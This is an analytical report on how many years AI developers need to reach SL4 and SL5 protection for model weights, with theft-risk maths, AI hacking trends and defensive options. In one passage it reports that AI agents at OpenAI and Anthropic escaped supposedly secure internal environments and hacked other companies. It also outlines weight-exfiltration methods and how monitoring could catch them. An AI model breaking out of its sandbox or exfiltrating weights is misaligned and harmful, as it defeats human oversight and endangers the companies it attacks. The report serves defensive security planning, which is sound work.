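**Constant use and fast change.** Google and Anthropic both had to secure systems that were growing quickly. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that staff would flood the security team with requests for exceptions. It adds that in-house replacements for outside software may start with more undiscovered flaws because far fewer people have used them. Its author guesses that even a reduced version of SL5 is at least several years away.

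Competition discourages a company from slowing down for security, and no binding rule forces it to. Policies like those described in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* depend on what a model can do rather than on a date, so other projects can delay the work, as happened with Anthropic's mock isolated network.

**Unfinished technology.** SL4 can use much existing equipment, but SL5 must wait for the new chip features that Thiergart and colleagues call for. Part of that wait overlaps with other work, so the table adds one to three years instead of the full development time.

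The sizes of these adjustments are judgments, and someone else could reasonably double or halve any of them. The table adds no time for overruns because the starting figures are actual durations, which already include them.

The IT data provide a rough check on the SL5 forecast. The illustrative SL5 schedule earlier in the report came to 45 months if all the main tasks began together. If it ran 24 percent late, like the typical public-sector IT project, it would take 56 months. It would take 63 months if it ran 41 percent late, and 90 months, or seven and a half years, if it took twice as long as planned. All three results fall inside the forecast range for SL5.

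Using the middle figures, a developer that committed the money in January 2027 would reach SL4 around the start of 2032 and SL5 in mid-2033. RAND's five-year figure, which leaves out verification, is a little shorter than the middle figure for SL5. After the two to three years in Nevo's proposal, a developer would have only the option of SL5. Dean's twelve months would be faster than any programme in the table, including the cockpit doors.

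### If only the technology companies count

Google, Microsoft and the browser makers resemble AI developers much more than ports or power stations do. Microsoft's programme has run for only two years, so it is weak evidence of the final duration. The other three technology cases took 3.5, 4 and at least 6 years.

Most of the adjustments now drop out. These companies already had money and control over their systems, and they worked under competition, without a binding rule, on systems in constant use. Taking off half a year for new data centres leaves 3, 3.5 and 5.5 years. With the same additions for unfinished technology as before, the forecast becomes:

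| Target | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL4 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| SL5 | 4 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The middle figures fall by a year, and the long ones by three and a half. This is probably the better forecast for a company whose leaders really put security first. However, it depends on only three cases, two of them from the same unusually capable company. All three also mainly changed how people and machines prove their identity, which is only one part of SL5.

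### Is AI security too new for any comparison?

One view is that AI developers can learn nothing useful from cockpit doors and smart cards, because nobody has tried to keep a file worth billions of dollars from the strongest intelligence agencies while thousands of chips use it all day.

People say much the same about ordinary projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, in *The Uniqueness Trap*, asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from one to ten how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare. They then checked the 59 projects rated seven or higher against more than 6,000 others, and found a similar earlier project for every one. One manager had given a ten to the first Czech installation of a standard warehouse program that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places.

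Each extra point on the scale was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points larger. This doesn't prove that the belief causes overruns, since difficult projects may both seem more unusual and overrun more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that neither complexity nor any of three other kinds of difficulty explained the result on its own, but other differences between the projects might.

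These were company IT projects, such as banks adapting to new regulations, so they don't show that SL5 has a close precedent. A better parallel is Sweden's 2004 attempt to estimate the cost of dismantling its nuclear power plants. Flyvbjerg had no data on such work and at first thought he couldn't help. The Swedish official in charge suggested using the overruns of roads, bridges and railways as a floor, assuming that dismantling nuclear plants would be riskier, and correcting the estimate later. The thirteen programmes can provide a similar floor for SL5.

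A developer can also split the project into parts and look for precedents for each. There are precedents for vetting staff, building secure rooms, moving people to a new network and checking suppliers, but not for the sealed devices that RAND proposed or for reliable screening of training data, because nobody has yet made either work. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) defends the method but concedes that it can miss extreme outcomes beyond all precedent, so the long end of the forecast for SL5 could be too short.

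AI developers could also work faster than the thirteen past programmes, none of which had much help from modern AI. AI may greatly shorten the software work, but it would do less to speed up a building or a chip that is already in production, so the short figure for SL5 is harder to reduce than the one for SL4.

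## What happens if attackers improve while defences are being built?

A developer that plans its defences against today's attackers may finish them late and find them too weak. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027. A developer that wanted to be ready by then would have had to start on SL4 in early 2022 and on SL5 in mid-2020, based on the middle estimates in the previous section. AI models have also become much better at hacking, and attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it. Physical limits on outgoing data should hold up best, because a better hacker still can't make a cable carry more than its design allows.

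### How fast AI models are improving at hacking

Researchers often measure AI progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies this measure to self-contained hacking problems. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than either trend predicted.

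Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures software work more broadly and found a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which fell to 89 days when it revised its set of tasks.

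The exact rates are uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't measure how much further its ability extends. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

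A model can improve more at one part of hacking than another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had just provided up to $100 million of free use for such searches. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

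In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger controls, and AISI didn't plant any weaknesses in it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

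The Zero Energy test network is a small example of a defence that would have worked against one generation of attackers but failed against the next. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through it took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out for a lot longer.

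The median run would fit within the several days and $1,000 that RAND allows OC1, its weakest class of attacker. But an amateur couldn't simply repeat it, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AI developers have security teams, and the test doesn't show whether one would have caught the model in time.

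Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. If such an analysis lasts only about a year, a developer would have to redo it several times during an SL5 programme.

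### Attacks outside the laboratory

US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using AI to break into several government agencies. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that the targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The attackers used a tool called Artex, which automates attacks and can hit several organisations in quick succession. Beijing denies such accusations. It is unclear from the public account how much the AI helped, since Chinese groups broke into government systems long before they had it.

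Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a group that the company links to Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the software until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Defenders could once slow an attacker down by learning to recognise its tools, but Anthropic says that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders" and that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get past new detection methods faster than defenders can develop them.

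The same report describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. All the attackers used models weaker than Mythos. Anthropic mainly sees misuse of its own products, so these cases can't show how common such attacks are.

The break-in most relevant to model weights was legitimate research. Three people at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, got into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They combined a flaw in OpenAI's public discussion forum with another in its login system to get into an employee's account, which was connected to OpenAI's internal code. Bradbury's *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (2026) reports that they reached an internal code repository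 less than 72 hours after they began investigating the first flaw. They avoided sensitive information, reported what they had found, and received $6,500 for the flaw on OpenAI's side.

The researchers didn't reach any weights, and the public account doesn't show whether they could have. An earlier Claude model had found the first flaw but couldn't turn it into a reliable attack. When Anthropic released the next version, the researchers had a working attack overnight. Attackers can benefit from a better model within a day, while a developer on a long security programme may wait years for a better chip. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report, but it could respond that quickly only because the researchers had told it.

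Attackers often exploit a flaw before defenders have a patch for it. Google's security staff track the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack using the flaw it fixes. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day by 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest figure at about minus seven days, which means that attacks now begin on average about a week before the patch is released.

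AI can't be the main cause of this fall, because nearly all of it had happened by 2024. The average also includes only flaws whose exploitation was detected. Still, prompt patching alone can't keep out an attacker who exploits a flaw before its patch is released. RAND gave the same reason for no longer relying on software alone at SL4.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the period in which a model is worth stealing to an attacker whom the developer can't yet stop:

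**Exposure window = start date + implementation lag − date the model becomes worth stealing**

If the result is zero or negative, the developer is ready in time. The start date is the day it commits money to the protection. Each class of attacker has its own window, because a developer might be able to stop criminals years before it can stop a foreign intelligence service.

Suppose a developer commits the money in January 2027, when it also first has a model worth stealing. Using the previous section's middle estimates, the window would be five years for the attackers SL4 should stop and six and a half years for those that require SL5 to stop. The window may have opened by April 2026, when Anthropic moved staff to security partly because it thought Mythos could attract well-resourced attackers. Counting from that month, the SL4 window would last five years and nine months.

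A longer window gives thieves more chances. Assume that they succeed at a constant average rate of *h* times a year while the window is open. Over a very short time *t*, the chance that nobody steals the model is about 1 − *ht*. Multiplying these chances together over a window of *W* years gives exp(−*hW*), so:

**Chance of at least one theft = 1 − exp(−hW)**

If *h* is 0.2, thieves succeed on average once in every five years of exposure. The chance of a theft is then 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33 percent, over two years and 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45 percent, over three.

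| Yearly theft rate | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 6.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 45% | 63% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 78% | 92% | 96% |

These rates are illustrative, because nobody has published a measured one. Most top-level state attacks stay secret, so a count of known thefts would understate the true rate, which depends on how many states want the model, how hard they try and how good the existing defences are. Even the leading cyber powers can run only a few OC5 operations a year, so the rate for any one developer might be low until its model became a top priority.

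The rate probably won't stay constant either. If it started at 0.1 and doubled every year as attackers improved, the chance of a theft over three years would be 64 percent, compared with 26 percent if it stayed at 0.1. The last year of a programme would then be the most dangerous, so a delay near the end would add more risk than the same delay at the beginning.

### How long a safety margin lasts

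The calculation so far covers only whether the protection is finished. Even if it is, it may be too weak by then, because the designers have to settle some parts of it years in advance and attackers may improve in the meantime.

Suppose a developer designs defences that could stop an attack *m* times as strong as anything it faces today. If the strength of attacks doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). The defences stop being adequate when this factor reaches *m*, which gives:

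**Months until the margin runs out = d × log2(m)**

For example, a doubling time of six months (*d* = 6) leaves an eightfold margin (*m* = 8) enough for three doublings, or 18 months. A programme that takes 36 months spans six doublings, so it needs a margin of 2^6, or 64, which would be only just enough on the day the work finished. To last another two years, the defences would need a margin of 2^10, or 1,024.

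The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The table applies the formula to the rates at which models' time horizons have grown.

| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | How long an eightfold margin lasts | Margin needed for 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, hacking since 2019 | 9.8 months | 29 months | 13 |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 24 months | 23 |
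| The illustration above | 6 months | 18 months | 64 |
| Lyptus Research, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 months | 17 months | 80 |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 14 months | 200 |
| METR, software since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months | About 5,000 |

Benchmark scores don't measure the strength of an attack, so these are not forecasts. A model that can do a two-hour task instead of a one-hour task can't necessarily break into twice as many networks. AISI's tests mostly lack active defenders, and a real operation may take months and require an insider. Many of RAND's 38 ways to steal weights, such as bribery and armed break-ins, depend little on hacking skill. But benchmarks can also understate the threat, because AISI limits the computing power a model can use and a state wouldn't.

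RAND's scale describes attackers by what they can spend, which gives another way to picture a margin. An OC4 operation has ten times the budget of an OC3 operation, and OC5 has a hundred times the budget of OC4. If AI doubled what attackers could achieve with the same money every six months, a criminal group at OC3 would match today's OC4 in about 20 months, and an OC4 operation would match today's OC5 in about 40 months.

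Real attackers won't follow this schedule exactly, since money can't buy everything a state has, such as the power to compel a supplier. But the comparison shows why a fixed list of controls can go out of date. A security level is defined by the class of attackers it should stop, so it needs more controls as those attackers get stronger. Leading developers took about 19 months to get from SL2 to roughly SL3. If the requirements for SL3 rose by a whole level in about the same time, developers would be no closer to meeting them.

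### The latest safe start date

Setting the exposure window to zero gives the latest date on which a developer could start and still be ready:

**Latest safe start = date the model becomes worth stealing − implementation lag**

Anthropic expects that automated research could first affect fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, and that fast progress there might quickly change the balance of power between countries. A state would have an obvious reason to steal a model capable of such research. The table below therefore uses early 2027, the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible for such a model, and a second date three years later.

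| Programme | Lag | Latest start for early 2027 | Latest start for early 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL4, all thirteen past programmes | 5 years | Early 2022 | Early 2025 |
| SL5, all thirteen past programmes | 6.5 years | Mid-2020 | Mid-2023 |
| SL4, technology companies only | 4 years | Early 2023 | Early 2026 |
| SL5, technology companies only | 5.5 years | Mid-2021 | Mid-2024 |
| Option of SL5, Nevo's national sprint | 2 to 3 years | Early 2024 to early 2025 | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
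| SL5, Dean's emergency programme | 1 year | Early 2026 | Early 2029 |

Every date in the column for early 2027 has passed, some before anyone could reasonably have acted on them. RAND didn't publish its security levels until 2024, and few people in 2020 were planning to defend a language model against a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic's date is the earliest it considers plausible, and may be years too early. But even if such models don't arrive until early 2030, only Nevo's and Dean's estimates leave any time to start, and both assume a large government programme that doesn't exist yet. On the middle estimates, a developer that commits money in January 2027 won't reach SL4 until 2032 or SL5 until mid-2033, so it will be ready in time only if its models aren't worth stealing before then.

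The middle estimate is also a risky basis for a deadline, since a programme could easily take longer. A cautious developer would subtract the longest plausible lag, which is twelve years for SL5. That would have meant starting in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, and no company could have done so. It is more useful for developers working now to ask how long the window will stay open and how to reduce the chance of theft until it closes.

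### Do defenders gain as much from AI?

The margin calculation assumes that attackers improve while defences stand still, but defenders also use AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes how AI can help them harden their systems and detect threats. Epoch AI quotes the security company Palo Alto Networks as saying that advanced models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

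The formula can allow for defences that also improve. If attacks double in strength every *d* months and defences double every *D* months, with *D* longer than *d*, the attackers' relative strength doubles every 1 / (1/*d* − 1/*D*) months. With *d* = 6 and *D* = 12, this is every 12 months. An eightfold margin would then last 36 months instead of 18, long enough for the example programme. If defences doubled every eight months, the margin would last six years. If defences improved as fast as attacks, the margin would never run out.

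Nobody has measured *D* for an AI developer, but there are some reasons for optimism. A developer can use its own unreleased models to search for flaws before outsiders have equally good ones. The number of serious flaws in a given program may also be limited. The software library curl had already been through several AI scans when its maintainers tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If other well-tested programs are like curl, defenders may eventually find most of the flaws that attackers could use, although software changes constantly and new code brings new flaws.

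Attackers keep two advantages even when a developer gets better at finding flaws. They need only one way in, and they don't have to keep a business running while they look for it. The developer has to fix each flaw on every machine, and some fixes interrupt research or service to customers, so how fast it can repair flaws everywhere matters more than how fast it can find them.

AI may also shift the advantage to areas where people still add something, such as the use of insiders and operations that combine hacking with physical access. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued in a commentary that this will happen if both sides can find flaws equally well. States have long experience of both methods. The shift would make staff vetting and secure buildings more important for an AI developer, and those are among the slower parts of the programme.

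One theft could also make later thefts more likely. A developer's early access to its best model gives it an advantage over attackers only while they don't have the model. If a state stole a model that was very good at hacking, it could remove the safeguards and use the model against its next target, perhaps the same developer. The constant rate in the exposure model would be too low after the first such theft.

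### Defences that keep their strength

As attackers improve, physical limits weaken more slowly than software defences. Under the rate limit in RAND's example, stealing the useful part of a model would take about 28 years. To finish in two years, the thief would have to compress the file by another factor of 14. Better model compression might help, but better hacking wouldn't.

A skilled attacker would look for a way around the limit, such as a forgotten maintenance line or an employee who can carry out a disk, and AI could help with the search. So the margin formula applies better to connections the developer has overlooked than to the limit itself, and testing for such connections would have to continue as long as the site was in use.

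Encryption can hold for decades and then weaken suddenly when someone finds a better method of attack, as with the weaknesses that AI companies disclosed this month. A steady doubling time is therefore a poor description of attackers' progress against encryption. A flaw in a chip's silicon could come to light just as suddenly.

The defences that stay effective longest are often the ones that take longest to build. A developer can improve its software within weeks but has to keep improving it. A physically isolated site takes years to build, but the most important limit it places on attackers doesn't depend on how skilled they become. It is therefore risky to postpone building the site just because the software is working well.

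### How much partial protection helps

The exposure model also treats a developer as completely unprotected until the last control is in place. In reality, some protection during those years should lower the theft rate. Take a five-year window with a starting rate of 0.2. If quick improvements halve the rate to 0.1 after one year, and further work halves it again after three, the total exposure is:

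0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.5

The chance of theft is then 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39 percent, compared with 63 percent if the rate never changed. Cutting the programme from five years to three, with no early improvements, would give 45 percent. In this example, making two improvements early reduces the chance of theft more than finishing two years sooner.

The improvements have to cover every copy of the weights. Even a loose limit on the outflow from all sites could help a great deal, but fully securing one site while another stays open would barely change the theft rate. The early improvements also have to work against the state attacker. A control that keeps out criminals may do nothing to stop a planted agent, in which case the state's theft rate stays at 0.2.

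### What if other models catch up?

A stolen model is worth less if the thief could soon download something similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, with leading closed models. In mid-2026, the best open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

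If the gap stays at about six months, a thief gains at most about half a year on any released model. At a theft rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of losing a particular model during that half-year is about 10 percent. But the developer will have released another model by then, and the thief can try again. Over five years there would be ten such periods, and the chance of losing at least one model would still be 63 percent. Rivals catching up therefore reduces the damage from a theft, but not the chance of one happening over the five years.

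Half a year could still be very valuable, because a state that stole a model able to automate AI research could spend those months building something better, and might keep its lead after the stolen model was out of date. Developers also have unreleased models that are more advanced than any AISI could compare, so a thief inside the company might gain a longer lead than AISI measured. AISI tested only hacking ability, and it warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

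As open models catch up with closed ones, attackers also get stronger, because they can run an open model without its safeguards. If the gap stays the same, the hacking ability that AISI measured in the best closed models of late 2026 will be available to everyone by about the middle of 2027. That gives a developer enough time to patch a lot of software, but not to build a secure data centre.

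## What could shorten the delay?

Starting the slow work early would help most, because a developer that already had the buildings, chips and vetted staff could switch to SL5 in months. AI can speed up the software work and perhaps the final tests, but it helps much less with the chips and buildings, which take longest. Developers can limit outgoing data and access within months, which makes theft harder in the meantime but doesn't bring SL5 any closer. Governments could help with secure sites and vetting. Slowing AI development would also give developers more time to improve security, but one that waited alone for SL5 would lose its lead long before reaching it.

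### Preparing early without switching on

Under the strategy that Nevo and the SL5 Task Force call optionality, a developer pays now for the items with the longest lead times and works normally until a model needs the protection. If a developer started the 45-month example programme described earlier only when an alarming model appeared in January 2030, it would finish in October 2033. If it had prepared in advance and then managed the Task Force's six-month switch, it would finish in July 2030.

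Starting early doesn't shorten the work, so the developer has to begin years before it knows whether it will need SL5. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety policies, suggests that companies start with the work AI won't speed up much, since AI will probably do a lot of the rest before anyone needs SL5. On that advice, companies would start with the shielded buildings and the chips.

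Chips with stronger security and shielded data centres can do ordinary work until SL5 is needed, so the developer loses only the extra cost and any speed the protections take away. Vetted staff are a continuing expense because the draft standard calls for new checks every 13 months on people in the most sensitive jobs. A developer with 200 such people would need about 185 repeat checks a year, even if it never operated at SL5. Those people would also have to accept restrictions on their later employment, which some good engineers might refuse.

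A pilot site like those Nevo proposes would be cheaper than a full site, and builders could use it to find design mistakes before repeating them in a site that costs billions. Guards and engineers could also practise there. Nevo also wants the pilots to handle sensitive government work until they are needed in an emergency, which would keep the equipment in regular use and the staff in practice.

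The best evidence for optionality is the federal smart-card sprint of 2015, though even that left more than a quarter of users uncovered.

An option that nobody has tested may fail when the developer needs it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and hacked into other companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Those environments were in daily use. An isolated network left idle for three years would probably have more faults, because the company's software would have changed many times since anyone last ran it there.

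The six-month promise also leaves little time for testing. In the example programme, final testing alone took nine months, so a developer would have to do at least part of it before the emergency. The developer could move a real research team onto the isolated network for a few weeks each year while attackers tried to get data out. This would slow the team down, which optionality is meant to avoid, but it would affect only a few people at a time.

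The company also has to be willing to use the security measures it has prepared. AI Lab Watch notes that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. A developer under such competitive pressure might have the measures ready and still delay using them.

### AI doing the security work

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, with a computer checking every step. It used to be far too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small kernel (the core program of an operating system), took about 20 person-years.

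Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Even if all fifteen people listed on Anthropic's page had worked on it full-time for six weeks, they would have spent less than two person-years.

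But the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Claude proved that 239 existing test programs, each of which feeds data into one part of a library, finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check, for any input under 64 megabytes. This rules out a common source of break-ins, but it wouldn't reveal a program that runs without these faults and still gives the wrong person access. The proofs also assume a program that does one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V processor, while most data-centre servers use x86 or Arm chips.

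Other teams are already working on the more common chips. The security company Zellic published what it believes is the first proof covering a complete Linux program on x86 (Leip 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). For Arm chips, researchers at Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging app (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The DeepMind proofs cover much more than the absence of crashes, showing, for example, that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

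The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but people need to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, and don't have to read the rest. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that AI suits this work because the proof checker rejects any nonsense the model writes, and the model has to try again.

People still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells this skill, but independent evidence also shows that the assumptions matter. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes a flaw in the software that runs programs written in Lean, a language for checked proofs. Random testing of a verified compression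 program exposed the flaw, which no proof about the program itself could have ruled out.

AI also finds flaws much faster than people can deal with them. By late May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed about 91 percent of those, but only 97 fixes had gone into the original projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. An AI developer should do better because it can patch its own code without waiting for volunteers, but it would still need people to check that thousands of fixes didn't break anything.

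AI could shorten the example programme by speeding up the final testing, because nothing comes after it. Cutting the tests from nine months to five would reduce the total from 45 months to 41, although people would still have to test the guards, doors and shielding. Faster software work wouldn't shorten the programme, because the chips set its length. Proofs about software might catch a mistake in a chip's design before it goes to the factory, which could save the developer from waiting for another generation, but the factory would need just as long to make the chip. Proofs also can't make an electrical transformer arrive sooner, or replace an investigator's interviews with people who know an applicant and the official who then decides.

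### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data works whatever method the thief uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. The time a theft takes is the file's size divided by the transfer rate, so stealing one terabyte at one megabyte per second takes about 11.6 days.

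A thief can shorten the delay by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that weights can shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss if the thief uses some computing power to restore the model afterwards. Their main experiments used small models, but they found signs that large ones compress even better.

The table shows how this affects a one-terabyte model. The last column estimates how many customers each limit would allow, assuming each customer receives ten pages of text a day at three kilobytes a page.

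| Limit for the whole site | Full file | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times | Text customers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.9 million |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 72 days | 11.6 days | 29,000 |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example) | 285 years | 18 years | 2.9 years | 320 |

Under RAND's limit, stealing the weights would still take almost three years in the worst case, compared with 28 years under RAND's assumption of tenfold compression. The limit would also let the model serve only about 320 customers. That could suit a model used by a few hundred researchers inside the company, but it would be unworkable for a popular product, especially one that sends images or video.

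The limit also has to apply to the total data leaving by all routes. If ten servers each had their own limit of one megabyte per second, a thief who controlled all ten could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 28 hours. A thief could do the same across several sites that each hold a copy.

Customer traffic is the hardest route to close, because a thief can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a separate, trusted computer regenerate some of the answers with the same model and the same random numbers. The two versions should be almost identical, so there is little room to hide anything. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model through customer traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Anthropic's project to check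 that answers come from the right weights uses a related idea.

Compression could undo much of that gain. If the thief shrank the file to a sixteenth of its size, the theft would take 12.5 days instead of 200, and at a hundredth it would take two. The trusted computer also needs its own copy of the model, which the developer has to protect. Even so, the check and the limit work well together, because each slows the thief and a slow theft is easier to notice. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance of finishing undetected as (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the number of days. If *p* is 1 percent, a thief who needs 11.6 days has an 89 percent chance of escaping notice, while one who needs 200 days has a 13 percent chance.

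Developers could tighten the limits further by sending less data. Text compresses much better than weights, so compressing the answers leaves less spare capacity that a thief could use to send out weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests keeping the strongest model behind a very tight limit, where it can only answer short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues similarly suggest that a protected model could send out plans for experiments that weaker models outside would carry out. The quality of the work would probably suffer, but nobody seems to have measured by how much at a leading developer.

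### Fewer people and fewer copies

The quickest measure is to reduce the number of people who can copy the weights, and Anthropic did some of this in its 2026 hardening effort. The benefit can be large. Suppose each person with access has a one in a thousand chance each year of stealing the weights for a foreign state. The chance that at least one person does so in a given year is 63 percent if 1,000 people have access and 2 percent if 20 do. The real gain would be smaller, because a spy agency would concentrate on those 20 and some of the other 980 might find a way to regain access.

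Deleting a copy also removes a site to guard and a route out. In the example with a limit of one megabyte per second per site, a thief could collect the full file in 2.3 days with access to five sites, but would need 11.6 days with access to one. However, companies keep copies in several regions so that customers get quick answers and the service survives a power cut. Keeping fewer copies would be easiest for unreleased models, which have no customers and are often the ones most worth stealing.

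These measures reduce the chance of a theft during the 45 months, but none of them shortens that period. A developer can introduce them without waiting for new chips or a new building. A limit that a state attacker can't switch off does need dedicated hardware, but that hardware is far simpler than an AI chip.

### What governments could do

Governments could start by telling developers which methods foreign spies use. If classified cases showed that nobody steals data by listening through walls, builders could leave out the soundproofing. If the cases showed that spies do use this method, developers could install soundproofing from the start and avoid rebuilding later. Sharing this information is inexpensive, but companies would need staff with security clearances, and the government would put its sources at some risk.

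US agencies already share some warnings publicly. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation doesn't require the weights, so most SL5 controls wouldn't stop it. But the copies usually perform much worse than the original, so a state still has good reason to steal the weights.

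Faster clearances wouldn't shorten the example programme either, but they would help a developer that had everything else ready. Government vetting might also be more thorough than a company's own, though it would probably exclude many foreign engineers.

Government-owned sites could save time on the buildings, because a government can accredit its own facility and set the rules early, so architects wouldn't have to guess them. Thiergart and colleagues add that the government and its contractors can use NSA-certified encryption devices that are stronger than commercial ones. But the full-scale sites come last in Nevo's plan, and the government would still have to wait for electrical transformers. Its record on smart cards and contractors' networks also gives little reason to expect it to move quickly.

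Binding rules would address a different delay, the years before anyone commits money. Writing them can take a long time, as it did for the power grid, and companies may wait for the final text before they order anything. A short rule would avoid some of that wait. It could forbid developers to run their most capable models at any site without a tested limit on outgoing data, and leave the rest of SL5 for later. A site that didn't comply would have to stop running those models, the same kind of cut-off that worked for cockpit doors.

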